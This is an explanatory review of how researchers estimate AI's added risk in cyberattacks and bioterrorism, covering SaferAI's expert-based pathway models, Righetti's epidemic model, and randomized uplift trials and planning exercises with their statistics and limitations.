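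The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. An expert who disagrees with everyone else has some reason to be less certain. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. So for some experts, the width of the range had little to do with how unusual the guess was. This doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

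Two of the nine experts gave answers that looked odd. One put a factor's value with AI at only a third of its baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The other gave the same value at every level of ability. On such a small panel, slips like these can noticeably affect the result.

Estimated uplift rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because experts found BountyBench's real flaws more informative than Cybench's puzzles, or because the chosen BountyBench tasks covered a wider range of difficulty.

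### Combining the answers

When fitting a curve to each answer, the researchers treated the expert's best guess as the most likely value, because that is what people tend to give when asked for one number. Probabilities got a type of curve that stays between 0 and 100%. For quantities, they used a type with a simple formula for its average:

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

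The lowest and highest values are the ends of the fitted curve, which lie outside the expert's own range. If the most likely damage from an attack is $100,000 and the curve runs from $20,000 to $1 million, the average is about $237,000, more than twice the most likely value.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the factors. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's curves. Suppose there are two experts and only two factors. One expert expects 10 attacks a year with a 1% chance of success, and the other expects 100 attacks with a 10% chance. Keeping each expert's answers together gives either 0.1 or 10 successful attacks a year, with an average of about 5. Mixing one expert's number of attacks with the other's chance of success would add combinations that neither expert believes, lower the average to about 3 and make the extreme results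 less common. SaferAI's procedure preserves disagreement between experts, but once the AI's ability is fixed, it still draws each factor independently from the chosen expert's curves.

The researchers organize all this as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity directly affects another. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors that depend on them, so changing a score updates all of those factors. If the researchers are unsure how capable the attackers' AI is, they can enter a spread of scores instead of one. The shared score also accounts for one reason that steps succeed or fail together, which is that an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others.

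The network can also handle alternative methods. If an attacker can try two independent methods, with success rates of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 44%, which is the sum of the two rates minus the 6% chance that both work. If using one method rules out the other, the attacker gets only one of those chances, and the network needs a different rule. For a simple chain of necessary steps, the network gives the same answer as multiplying the probabilities. Its main benefit there is that readers can see which quantities the researchers connected and which they left separate.

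SaferAI kept its networks fairly simple. They contain enough information to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, but not to answer every question about how one step affects another. A fuller network would need many more estimates. If an event depends on three yes-or-no conditions, someone has to supply a probability for each of eight combinations, and with ten conditions there are 1,024.

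### What the nine cyber models found

The researchers compared the baseline with the best AI results available in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running the model o3-high, had solved 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. Estimated risk, measured as expected economic damage per year, rose in seven of the nine scenarios:

| Attackers' level on RAND's scale | Scenario | Estimated risk with AI of late 2025 |
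|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and email fraud | Higher |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| 2 | Theft of login details for sale | Higher |
| 3 | Overloading an online service | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Higher |
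| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

The two decreases partly result from how the simulated experts gave their ranges. Some did argue that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which would support a real decrease. But the experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the earlier damage example, replacing the curve from $20,000 to $1 million with one from $50,000 to $150,000 would cut the average from $237,000 to $100,000, even though the most likely value stayed the same. The model would then show AI reducing the damage when no expert had said so. The same effect could have made the increases in other scenarios too small, so the count of seven in nine is less reliable than it looks.

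Phishing had the largest proportional increase. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalized messages and gather information about targets. Beyond that, the researchers found no clear relationship between attackers' skill and how much AI raised the risk. Estimated risk rose further with AI that could reliably complete both benchmarks.

The researchers also measured how much each of the four factors contributed, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers, quadrupled their chance of success and changed nothing else, harm would rise eightfold, with a third of the credit going to the number of attackers and two-thirds to success. No factor dominated across SaferAI's scenarios. A factor could contribute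 a lot in one scenario and little in another, or even reduce the estimated harm. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' explanation was that infrastructure and the risk of attracting the police also limited attackers.

Two pairs of scenarios were designed to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets. The ransomware models showed little evidence of this, because the number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly changed for large ones. In the infrastructure models, AI drew relatively more attackers to large facilities, especially at the highest level of ability, but successful attacks rose less at large facilities than at small ones.

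Uncertainty increased with AI capability in almost every scenario. The human experts' estimates for ransomware against small companies became especially skewed, with a minority of very high simulated results pulling the average increase in risk above the range that contained the middle half of the results. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, which suggests that much of it would remain even with better data on any one of them.

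The researchers call the results illustrative and warn against using them "directly for decision making without further validation", mainly because simulated experts are still experimental. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as judging which risks deserve attention first. This is reasonable for large differences that hold up under several sets of assumptions, but less convincing for small ones, because the shape of a range can turn an increase into a decrease.

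Two other simplifications tend to raise the estimates. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because determined attackers can often get around current safeguards. They also keep defenses as they were, although defenders will use AI too. They note that they could account for safeguards by multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets access. Anterola and colleagues include an adjustment of this kind, which equals 1 for a model that anyone can use through a developer's online service. It is lower for a model with restricted access and can be higher for one with open weights.

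### A simpler model of bioterrorism

Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI, a nonprofit research organization, uses the same basic idea with far fewer parts. It covers attacks by one to five people who are not working for a state or a terrorist organization. The harm it considers is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on AI's contribution to biological risk.

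The model multiplies six parameters, which broadly cover how many people have relevant training and resources, how likely they are to succeed technically and then in practice, how many would try, whether an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. Righetti makes separate estimates for specialists, science graduates and everyone else, because ability varies greatly with education and experience. The less specialized groups are much larger, so the risk depends heavily on how much AI helps them.

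Righetti has education statistics, and research on natural pandemics to help estimate the number of deaths, but rates the evidence as low for three of the six parameters: technical success, the number of people who would try, and the chance of an epidemic. To fill the gaps, the report draws on past terrorism cases, expert interviews, survey answers and reference classes, which are groups of similar events with a known frequency. To estimate how long attackers persist with a difficult project, for example, Righetti relied mainly on terrorism cases, but as a sanity check also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The report admits that these are poor comparisons for terrorism, but they at least show whether the other estimates are wildly out of line with ordinary human behavior.

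Righetti then considers a hypothetical case in which a randomized trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who complete a demanding virology exercise by 10 percentage points, and a separate exercise finds that AI also helps substantially with planning. The model's estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, before any new safeguards. The 90% interval is 0.02% to 1.4% at the baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with an interval of 1,200 to 305,000 for the second figure.

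Only part of this increase comes directly from the imagined trial. The trial would test science graduates, so Righetti has to judge how much the same AI would help specialists and people without a science degree. The scenario also assumes that more non-specialists would try if success seemed more likely, which is plausible but not something a laboratory trial can measure.

The assumption matters because the parameters multiply. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only the science graduates' technical success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when Righetti raised only the share of them who would try. Raising both took the figure above 100,000. A developer who considered ability but not motivation could therefore badly underestimate the risk, even with an excellent trial.

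The medians from Righetti's panel of experts and superforecasters were broadly similar to the author's figures. An online calculator lets anyone try their own values.

### Detail against transparency

SaferAI's design can start from an AI model's actual benchmark scores and show whether the estimated harm rises because of more attackers, more attempts, a higher success rate or greater damage. Righetti's model starts from a trial result that someone would first have to obtain. Its estimate of technical success covers a long series of different tasks, so if two experts disagree about it, the model can't show which task they disagree about.

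SaferAI's model is so detailed that few readers could check it all. Its nine scenarios together need thousands of estimates, each with its own range and explanation. Publishing them makes the model transparent in principle, but a reader might need days to find the handful that matter most. Righetti's assumptions, by contrast, fit in a table on one page, so someone who thinks fewer people would attempt an attack can find that number, change it and see the result within a minute.

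Extra detail may also add less accuracy than it seems to. Workshop participants doubted that current data justify complex models, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Each new factor needs its own evidence and may be correlated with the existing ones. Going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. But a simple model can hide its difficulties inside a few broad numbers. Righetti's technical success rate, for example, is easy to understand, but estimating it still requires thinking about everything that could go wrong.

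Who chooses the values matters as much as how many there are. Righetti chose all the main values, so they reflect a consistent view of the threat, but only one person's. SaferAI's panel adds more views, but its members may be picturing different attacks. Researchers can also use a model's structure without following the same process for choosing its values. Anterola and colleagues reused SaferAI's six steps for cyber risk but set the values themselves, and they describe these values as illustrations that proper expert estimates should replace.

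Anterola and colleagues also tried the structure on biological risk and decided that the evidence was too thin to support a number. Righetti did produce one, but for a different purpose. Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum threshold that outsiders could use to audit every company, which would require a figure that companies couldn't easily dispute. Righetti wanted to find out whether a certain test result should cause concern, and an interval from 0.15% to 13% can help with that even though it would make a poor legal limit.

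*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends building several models instead of seeking a single best one. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order, which would be enough for someone deciding what to fund first. SaferAI's and Righetti's results can't be checked against each other in this way, because one set concerns money lost to cyberattacks and the other deaths in epidemics. Such a check would require a detailed model and a simple model of the same attack.

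## Controlled trials that measure task success

An uplift trial is the most direct way to measure how much AI helps people with particular tasks, which is evidence that pathway models require. If participants are randomly assigned to work with or without AI and the groups are large enough, a big difference in success is probably due to the AI. A benchmark can't measure how much AI helps people, because a model that answers every question correctly may be little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

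### How a trial works

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the best-documented laboratory trial. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail.

The researchers advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four-fifths of those who joined were undergraduates, and half came from a biological science. The result therefore applies to laboratory beginners who probably knew more biology than most people their age.

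An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, because people who choose to use AI may be keener than others or better at finding information. The random numbers were drawn from a public US government source at times registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result.

The control group provided a pre-AI baseline. Its members could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read online forums but not post questions. Firewalls blocked AI tools, email and messaging. The AI group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

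Asking novices to make a dangerous virus would be unethical, so the researchers chose harmless tasks that require similar skills. Participants practiced measuring tiny volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured an amount of RNA. The tasks used unrelated materials, so together they didn't form a working procedure for making anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

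Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups, so the staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each one came from. The participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

The researchers also pre-registered the trial, recording its main outcome before it began: success at all three core tasks (growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus). They registered a detailed analysis plan later, but before they learned who was in which group. Otherwise, they could have searched the results for the most striking comparison, since the trial had five tasks, several milestones and two ways of treating dropouts.

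Researchers can still change a pre-registered trial, but readers can see what changed. After this trial, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original target, because they had supplied too little material to make that target realistic. They didn't yet know which group each participant was in, so they couldn't have made the change to favor one group.

### Why rare success makes uplift hard to detect

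Two groups will seldom do equally well even if AI has no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if luck alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A trial's statistical power is its chance of giving a significant result when AI really does have an effect of a certain size. For 90% power, and a test that looks only for improvement, a standard approximation is:

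people needed per group ≈ 8.6 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

If AI doubles the success rate from 40% to 80%, a trial needs about 22 people per group to detect the difference. If AI doubles it from 5% to 10%, the trial needs about 470 per group, because a few lucky successes can hide such a small difference or make one appear where none exists.

Success becomes rare when someone has to complete several hard tasks. Hong and colleagues assumed that 53% of the control group would succeed at growing cells, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus. Multiplying these rates gives 13%, but the researchers planned for 18.8% because they expected people who were good at growing cells to be good at producing the virus too. They assumed that 40.4% would complete all three tasks with AI. About 75 people per group would be enough to detect that difference.

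The tasks turned out to be much harder than that. Only 6.6% of the control group completed all three, a lower rate than the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents had predicted. With success so rare, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling.

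### What the Active Site trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The difference between the rates is more informative. Its interval runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher, which excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's hypothetical trial. The comparison is rough, because Righetti had science graduates in mind and most of Active Site's participants hadn't graduated. Still, a trial too small to show whether AI doubled a rare success can make a large absolute gain unlikely.

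More people succeeded at some of the individual tasks. The rates for these in the table come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the ratios and intervals from Hong and colleagues:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
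| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The best evidence that AI helped is for growing cells. Luck alone would give the AI group an advantage as large as the one observed about 6% of the time, which just misses statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% succeeded with AI against 62.5% without) and significant. But the researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

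The researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, the exception being the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because someone who never reaches the third step can't complete the fourth, so an early lead carries forward. A statistical analysis that treated each task as a single sequence gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Getting further might eventually lead to success for an attacker with more than eight weeks, but it would matter much less to one who always got stuck at the last step.

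Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They assumed that AI's effect is similar, but not identical, across tasks, and they allowed for differences in participants' skill. When a task has few successes, the model pulls its estimate toward the average for all the tasks. This gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), even though fewer people completed the sequence with AI than without. For a typical task of this kind, including tasks the trial didn't cover, the ratio is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

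Both intervals include a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. Under the model, the probability that AI helps with a typical task is 85.5%. That seems a fair summary of the trial if AI's effects are similar across tasks. But if AI helps people grow cells and misleads them about DNA, the typical effect of 1.42 doesn't describe its effect on either task.

### A small trial and a case against significance tests

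Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, report a much smaller pilot trial. They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Within two attempts, four people with AI and three without it finished the procedure. Tests then confirmed the protein for three of the people with AI and two of those without it.

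The two groups differ by only one person on either count. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal significance tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather have researchers watch closely and record each mistake. While preparing the study, for example, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Counting successes wouldn't reveal a problem like that. But uplift has to be a number in a pathway model, and close observation of ten people can't supply a reliable one.

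They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, since a task that everyone finishes leaves no room for uplift. Active Site's core sequence met that condition, but too few people completed it to compare the groups. If AI helps people through only part of a very hard task, both groups fail and the results don't show the uplift. They also suggest splitting the procedure into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, which would help with this problem. Researchers could then see where AI helps, though they would learn less about whether anyone could complete the whole procedure.

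### A much larger effect at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found far more uplift. The study used eight sets of biology tasks that people can do entirely at a computer, such as troubleshooting an experiment from a written description or programming simulated laboratory equipment. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it.

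The researchers describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 is probably one as well, since 17% is about three and a half times 5%. On either measure, the effect is clear and much larger than Active Site's pooled estimate.

The sample was smaller and the design was different. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions, using AI on every other task. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, did the longer coding tasks, each with or without AI.

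The ten people in the first group produced nearly 400 answers. Comparing the same people with and without AI removes most of the effect of differences in ability, and having this many answers can make the result precise even when success is rare. But that precision applies mainly to those ten people. Another ten might use AI much better or worse, and several hundred answers from the same group can't show how much novices vary.

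Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores for comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. So the scores don't show that AI made novices as capable as experts given the same amount of time.

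AI models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the models scored 49.2% alone and novices using AI scored 25.3%, so a novice who copied a good model's answers would have outscored the average participant. Many participants checked the AI's answers, but beginners who check an expert's work sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

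AI gave no advantage in one long virology exercise, where the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The researchers think this is because they gave everyone the paper that the exercise was based on, so people without AI didn't have to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret. If their explanation is right, much of AI's value in a task like this comes from finding the right source, and an attacker who already has the source would gain little.

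### Why the results differ

An AI's answer can be all that a written test requires, but a laboratory task also requires someone to do manual work, such as keeping cells alive. Both groups of Active Site's participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading a description.

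But manual work can't be the whole explanation. If it were, AI should have helped most with assembling DNA, which involves a lot of planning on a computer, and least with growing cells, which depends heavily on technique. The trial's results suggest the opposite. Hong and colleagues report that the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

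Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks to see how much this mattered. Sixty people had requested materials for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but many had requested other pieces of DNA as well. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four others used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

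By this count, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original analysis implied. The true rate for the whole group may be lower, because people who chose the right pieces may have been more careful, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the next stage anyway. Still, bad advice clearly held many people back before their manual skill mattered.

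Differences between AI models explain little of the gap between the two 2026 studies, because both used models from about the same time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. But the results may not hold for newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and handle badly written questions better. A new trial might well find more uplift, though even with better advice on the DNA task, novices would still have to do the hands-on work themselves.

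Participants' limited skill in using AI probably reduced the effect in both studies. Two-fifths of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose problems. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Some people may also have used AI more because their cells kept dying and they needed more help.

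A longer time limit could either reduce or increase the measured uplift. Active Site's participants had 156 hours, while Zhang and colleagues set limits between 90 minutes and 13 hours. If AI mainly saves time, the uplift will be large under a short limit and shrink as the control group gets time to catch up. The six days that AI saved in growing cells fit this explanation. But 156 hours was too short for most participants to complete the hardest tasks, and with more time the AI group might have turned its lead in the early steps into completed tasks.

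The two studies also count success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each question separately, while Active Site's main outcome required success at every core task. An AI model that usually gives excellent advice but occasionally makes serious errors would score well on the first measure and badly on the second. The second is closer to what an attacker needs, at least if the attacker can't recover from the errors.

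### Newer models, experienced users and cybersecurity

By early December, no one seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size using late-2026 models. Developers have been quicker to publish benchmarks. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. The results can show whether newer models interpret such data more accurately, but not whether a novice using the same model would get an experiment to work.

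There is also little controlled evidence about experienced people doing laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and notes that experts may use AI to work in a neighboring field. Experienced biologists have taken part in planning exercises, but the outcome in those exercises is a panel's score for a written plan.

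The nearest evidence comes from ordinary research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. This fits the contrast between the two novice studies. However, the report doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't compare similar scientists with and without AI on the same experiment.

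A trial with experts would be harder to run. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial described its lessons in a post published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. They wrote that expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Research with possible military uses also needs closer oversight.

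Controlled trials are scarce in cybersecurity too, although they need no laboratory. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people who worked with AI during a 24-hour hacking contest, while autonomous AI agents attempted the same challenges. This design shows how people use AI and how they compare with agents, but not how well the same people would have done without AI. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used a system of AI agents. The student's progress can suggest what to test in a trial, but it can't show how much was due to the AI rather than the student's own ability.

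The results of a cybersecurity trial might be more like those of the computer-based biology study, because an AI agent can do many of the steps itself. In that case, the average gain from giving novices AI may matter less than what the agent can do with almost no help. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with AI working alone would be worth copying, because a trial that measured only people could mistake their poor use of a model for a limit on what the model can do.

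### What a trial leaves out

Trial participants are volunteers who have agreed to do something harmless, so a trial can't measure how many people would attempt an attack. Participants also differ from attackers in motivation. Someone determined to cause harm might keep going for years after a volunteer would have given up, or might panic at the first setback.

A trial also covers only part of what an attacker must do to cause harm. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and did not require its participants to combine the separate tasks into one project.

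It isn't clear whether trials overstate or understate the danger. METR's post warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because people take time to learn to use a model well and other developers may later build tools that make it more useful. Active Site's simplified tasks and its use of models without safety filters could have made AI look more useful than it would be in practice. Averages can also hide the people who matter most. If AI made one novice in a hundred highly capable and did nothing for the rest, a trial of 153 people would probably not detect it.

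New models arrive faster than trials can test them. According to METR's post, four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The researchers gave participants GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days, too late to affect most of the work. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but most of the costs were fixed, so adding another model would have been fairly cheap.

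The post proposes running large trials about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each new model between trials. A developer could strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial found more uplift than expected, but this would not work for a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

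## Planning exercises and red-team results

Researchers can't ethically let volunteers carry out an attack, so participants in a planning exercise only write down how they would do it, and experts score the plans. Randomly assigning participants to work with or without AI can make the comparison as fair as in a laboratory trial. But the scores still depend on expert judgment, unlike a laboratory result such as whether cells survive.

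### How a plan becomes a number

RAND ran one of the first of these exercises in 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe how eight experts scored plans from 1, for catastrophic flaws, to 9, for no flaws at all. Four of them judged whether the biology would work and four judged the operation. The researchers then combined the two averages:

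viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for its operation. The formula gives it 2.37, less than the ordinary average of 2.88, because a well-organized attack still fails if the weapon doesn't work. By the same reasoning, the researchers could have used the lower score, 1.25. The choice matters if AI mostly improves the stronger half of a plan.

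The steps on the scale are also unequal. A plan that improves from 2 to 3 will still almost certainly fail, while one that improves from 7 to 8 may become likely to succeed. An analyst therefore can't enter a half-point gain into a pathway model as a change in the chance of success.

Detailed rubrics leave graders less to decide. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the rubric for OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), listing what an ideal answer to each task would contain. Participants who missed an early step got no points for later steps in the same part, since a real attempt would have stopped there. The graders didn't know who had used AI, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style. Even with a rubric, a higher score for completeness may partly reflect how much people wrote down. OpenAI noticed that participants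 with AI wrote longer answers, while those using only the internet didn't always record every detail they had found.

If two graders score the same plan very differently, the score says as much about the grader as about the plan. But simple agreement can look high when nearly all the plans are bad. Suppose two graders each call 18 of 20 plans unworkable and 2 workable, and they never choose the same plan as workable. They still agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

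kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Graders who each picked two plans as workable at random would agree 82% of the time on average, so kappa is about −0.1, slightly worse than chance (1 would be perfect agreement).

Mouton and colleagues report that their experts generally agreed on most plans from the start, which is reassuring but less informative than an agreement statistic. At OpenAI, one expert scored the answers, a second confirmed the scores, and an AI model checked them again. Confirmation is weaker evidence than two independent scores because the first score can anchor the second expert's judgment.

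### Two early studies

RAND's main comparison involved twelve teams of three people playing attackers such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist group. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had an AI model, each a different one. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Plans made with AI scored 3.30 on average and those made without it 3.52, and none came close to the range RAND called satisfactory.

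The difference of 0.22 points was not significant. If AI had no effect, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. The scores alone support only the weaker claim that AI probably didn't raise the average by a full point. The researchers also read the teams' conversations with the models and found nothing that gave the AI teams a meaningful advantage, which supports their conclusion better than the scores do.

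Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. One of the four internet-only teams used the first page of its plan to dispute its scenario's premise, and it scored lower than both AI teams given the same scenario. With so few teams, this unusual one makes up a quarter of the comparison group.

RAND ran three extra teams, all with AI. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last among all fifteen. The third team knew AI models well, and its plan came first with a score of 5.24. However, only four experts scored that plan, and it didn't go through the joint discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. A similar reduction would probably have put it second. The discussion also changed scores by more than twice the measured difference between the groups with and without AI.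 The researchers attributed the team's success mainly to careful reading of academic papers, not to AI.

OpenAI tested 100 people who worked alone: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology, whom it called students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each participant had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and average completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41.

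None of these differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cutoff by the number of tests. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else, so the same scores could have been reported as significant uplift or as no significant uplift.

OpenAI also questioned whether significance tests suit this kind of work. They mainly protect against false alarms, but with a dangerous model, missing a real effect could be far worse. That is a good reason to publish the size of an effect and its interval, rather than only whether it was significant, but not to treat every positive difference as real. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, similarly pointed out that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants.

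The experts gained more than the students, but they used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the public version and spent some of their time dealing with its safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI. RAND's teams also had models with safeguards, and several complained of refusals. OpenAI suggested these safeguards as one reason its results were more positive than RAND's, along with its larger sample and differences in tasks and scoring.

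Walsh also objected that turning text into numbers can hide why a plan would fail. If AI helped a team correct one of two fatal errors, the plan still wouldn't work and its score might hardly change, but the team would be closer to a workable plan.

### Counting critical failures

Anthropic's later trials deal with part of this problem by counting fatal errors. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, describes one of these trials. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical requirements, and missing any one of these would guarantee that the procedure failed.

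| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six other biologists who had only the internet. It reportedly earned 0.64 of the available rubric points on average, compared with 0.37 for the internet-only group, a ratio of about 1.7. But the ratio of success rates is undefined, because nobody in either group wrote a complete protocol.

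Anthropic said it would consider the result notable if the average with AI fell below 1.8 critical failures. If protocols failed each of the 18 requirements independently 10% of the time, they would average 1.8 critical failures, and about 15% would have none. At an average of 4.3, under 1% would have none. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a fall from 4.3 to 1.8 could matter much more than the fall from 6.6 to 4.3.

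The groups were too small for precise comparisons between models. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5. This may be chance, or it may be because the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day to use its 16 hours. The improvement with Mythos Preview is larger, but differences between the participants could also explain some of it.

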